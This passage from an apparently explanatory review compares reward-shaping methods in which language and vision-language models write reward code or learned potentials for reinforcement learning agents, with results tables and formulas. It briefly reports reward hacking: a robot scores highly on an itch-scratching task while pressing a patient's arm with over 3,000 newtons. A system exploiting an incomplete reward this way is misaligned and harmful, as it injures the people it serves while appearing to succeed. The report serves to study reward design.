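| LavaGap (avoid lava) | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| DoorKey 5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
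| DoorKey 8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| UnlockPickup (key, door, box) | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| BlockedUnlockPickup (ball in the way) | 0% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| MultiRoom (six rooms) | 0% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 0% |
| ObstructedMaze (hidden key) | 0.5% | 7.4% | 6.6% | 6.5% |
| Reacher (simple arm) | 65.0% | 77.0% | 73.7% | 75.4% |
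| FetchReach (robot arm) | 6.5% | 7.5% | 12.8% | 8.0% |
| HalfCheetah (running) | 1,864 | 2,190 | 2,215 | 2,287 |
| Hopper (one-legged hopping) | 453 | 485 | 472 | 462 |

Revision helped most in DoorKey 8×8 and KeyCorridor, where every route passes the same key and door. Results were uneven even there, and one KeyCorridor run reached only 19%. In FourRooms, where the agent needs no key and can choose its route, every shaping reward made the agent perform worse.

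In the paper's main table, revision raises the success rate on LavaGap to 88.8%, but the figures above come from a later passage that uses a corrected count of successes. By that count, the agent did best without shaping.

The warnings caused a problem in Hopper, where the ordinary reward is large at every step and there is no success rate. The program therefore reported reward hacking after every trial, and the model removed useful parts of its code. Wang and colleagues replaced these warnings with ones based on the trend in returns, and the table shows the results with the new warnings. Training the unshaped agent for 1,600 episodes instead of 1,000 worked much better, with a return of 882.

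### How much the warnings helped

To find out what the model needed for its repairs, Wang and colleagues removed parts of the feedback.

| Feedback to the model | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus a general list of common mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| The same, plus warnings about this function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The general list accounts for most of the gain. The further gain from the warnings could be due to chance, and some warnings were probably false alarms. With the repaired DoorKey function, an agent that always gets the key and opens the door but reaches the goal only 10% of the time earns an average reward of about 0.6. This triggers the reward-hacking warning, although the agent is making good progress. In a test with three runs, removing that warning raised success in KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%.

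Revision is also less necessary when the first prompt is better or the model is stronger. With general guidance from the start, Claude Opus 5 reached 91.1% in DoorKey 8×8 and 84.2% in KeyCorridor on its first attempt, and 99.9% in both after revision. Haiku's KeyCorridor result fell from 52.1% to 46.5% after revision. Wang and colleagues made six such comparisons with three models, and none showed a statistically significant gain from revision. Having Haiku write three functions and keeping the best was also a strong alternative, reaching 92.3% in DoorKey 8×8 and 60.1% in KeyCorridor.

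*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* similarly found that only four of 30 refinements to such methods clearly helped, and that these were simple ones, such as summarizing the feedback.

### A potential learned from pairs of pictures

Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, use a model's judgements as a potential instead. The designer supplies only a short description of the goal, such as "Open a drawer." A vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, compares two pictures from the agent's experience and picks the one in which the goal is closer. A smaller network learns a score r for each picture that fits these choices:

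probability of choosing picture 1 = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The potential is

Φ = 0.9 / (1 + exp(−r))

and it is 0 at the end of an episode. Suppose a half-open drawer has a score of 2 and a closed one a score of 0. The network then expects the model to choose the half-open drawer 88% of the time. The potentials are 0.79 and 0.45, and going from the closed to the half-open drawer in one step would earn 0.99 × 0.79 − 0.45 = 0.33.

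The model compares 20 new pairs every 4,000 steps, or about 5,000 pairs in a full run of a million steps. After each batch, the program uses the latest potential to recalculate the shaping rewards of all stored steps.

Müller and Kudenko tested this on seven tasks for a simulated robot arm, four at a table and three in a kitchen, with five runs each. They also added the learned scores directly to the task reward, without turning them into a potential. Always choosing the same picture would be right 49.5% of the time.

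| Task | Correct choices | With the potential | With the scores as direct reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | 59.4% | faster than no shaping | interfered with learning |
| Open a window | 54.7% | faster | similar to the potential |
| Open a drawer | 47.7% | slightly faster | worse than no shaping |
| Open a door | 48.5% | slightly faster | worse than no shaping |
| Open a microwave | 75.3% | faster | similar to the potential |
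| Turn on a burner | 70.2% | faster | interfered with learning |
| Turn on a light | 60.4% | faster | interfered with learning |

In the button task, the potential even outperformed a detailed reward written by people. The kitchen tasks took longer, and some runs failed. The methods in the last two columns learn from the same type of judgement, so the difference between their results comes mainly from how they use it.

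### When the model judges the pictures wrongly

Many of the errors at the table occurred because the model chose the second picture at least 80% of the time, whatever the pictures showed. If it chooses the second picture when the same pair is shown in both orders, its answers contradict each other and largely cancel out in training. The potential then becomes flatter, so the agent gets less guidance but isn't steered the wrong way.

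To study worse errors, Müller and Kudenko replaced the model in the door task with a program that knew the right answers and gave wrong ones at a chosen rate. When at least 60% of the answers were correct, the agents learned faster. When fewer than 50% were correct, the potential tended to lead away from the goal, and the agents did worse than unshaped ones early in training. They later overtook the unshaped agents, even when every answer was wrong, perhaps because any potential makes the arm move around more.

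This is encouraging, but it comes from one task, in which an arm can still reach the door by chance. In a long maze, an agent could use up its whole training budget following a potential that leads away from the key.

Recordings can also leave out information needed to judge whether a robot succeeded. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two researchers watched recordings of robots and rated whether each had completed its task. The correlation between their ratings and the benchmark scores was 0.78 for robot arms at a table, but only 0.36 for robots assisting patients, where success can depend on how hard the robot presses.

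### Potentials from a language model's scores

*Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* proposes a potential based on a language model's score, from 0 to 1, for progress towards the current subgoal. In its calculations for a three-state task, four different potentials, including one with values up to 20 times the goal's reward, left the best policy unchanged.

However, the reported returns imply that the final state kept its potential, which is unsafe. If that potential were −2, finishing would have a shaped return of 0.9 − 0.81 × 2 = −0.72, leaving out the starting potential, which is the same for every policy. Going back and forth forever would have a higher return, −0.47, so the agent would never finish.

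The paper's general proof also has a gap. Each shaping reward uses the same subgoal for both of its terms, so the agent keeps part of the potential as a one-time bonus when the subgoal changes. The same thing happens in Wang, Poloczek and Jiang's method for choosing subgoal positions.

The researchers turned off the shaping in the training experiment because scoring every step would have taken weeks, so the experiment doesn't test it. Agents that received only the model's subgoals succeeded in 9.3% of episodes, compared with 28.1% for agents without them. With three runs each, this difference could easily be due to chance. The program never registered a subgoal as complete, because the model wrote instructions such as "Turn left to face east again" while the program looked for phrases such as "unlock the door".

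Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *World Potential Model*, trained agents using a language model's judgements of their progress. For each household task or science experiment, they drew up a list of milestones from one successful attempt. The model judged how far the agent had got along the list. On average, seven models placed the agent correctly 75% of the time.

Their agents learn from complete returns, in which ordinary potentials cancel out. Zhao and colleagues therefore discount later rewards by an extra factor ρ, which stops the cancellation but deliberately gives up the guarantee. Success rates were 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points higher than with training on outcomes alone in all six combinations of model and task. The extra factor also reduces the weight of the final outcome, so with ρ = 0.9, a success 20 steps away has 12% of the weight it would otherwise have.

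### Choosing between code and a potential

None of these experiments compares the best version of each approach on the same tasks. When the task reward is correct, the image experiments favor using a potential, because direct rewards hurt performance on tasks where the potential helped. The drawback is that an agent can lose time following a misleading potential.

A potential is less suitable if the task reward is incomplete. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, a robot that earned a high score for scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. If the task reward does not account for force, adding a potential does not make the best policy any gentler. Reward code can include a lasting penalty for pressing too hard, but then the penalty's size matters, and a high score on the original reward no longer shows that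 the robot is behaving well.

For mazes with keys and doors, a designer could combine the two approaches by having the language model write only the milestones and using a fixed formula to turn them into a potential. In DoorKey 8×8, the potential would be 0.2 after the agent picks up the key, 0.5 after it opens the door and 0 at the end. Reaching the goal would still earn about 0.5, and a mistaken milestone could not change the best policy. However, the agents in that study learn with PPO, so much of the guidance might cancel out. Wang and colleagues did not test this version.
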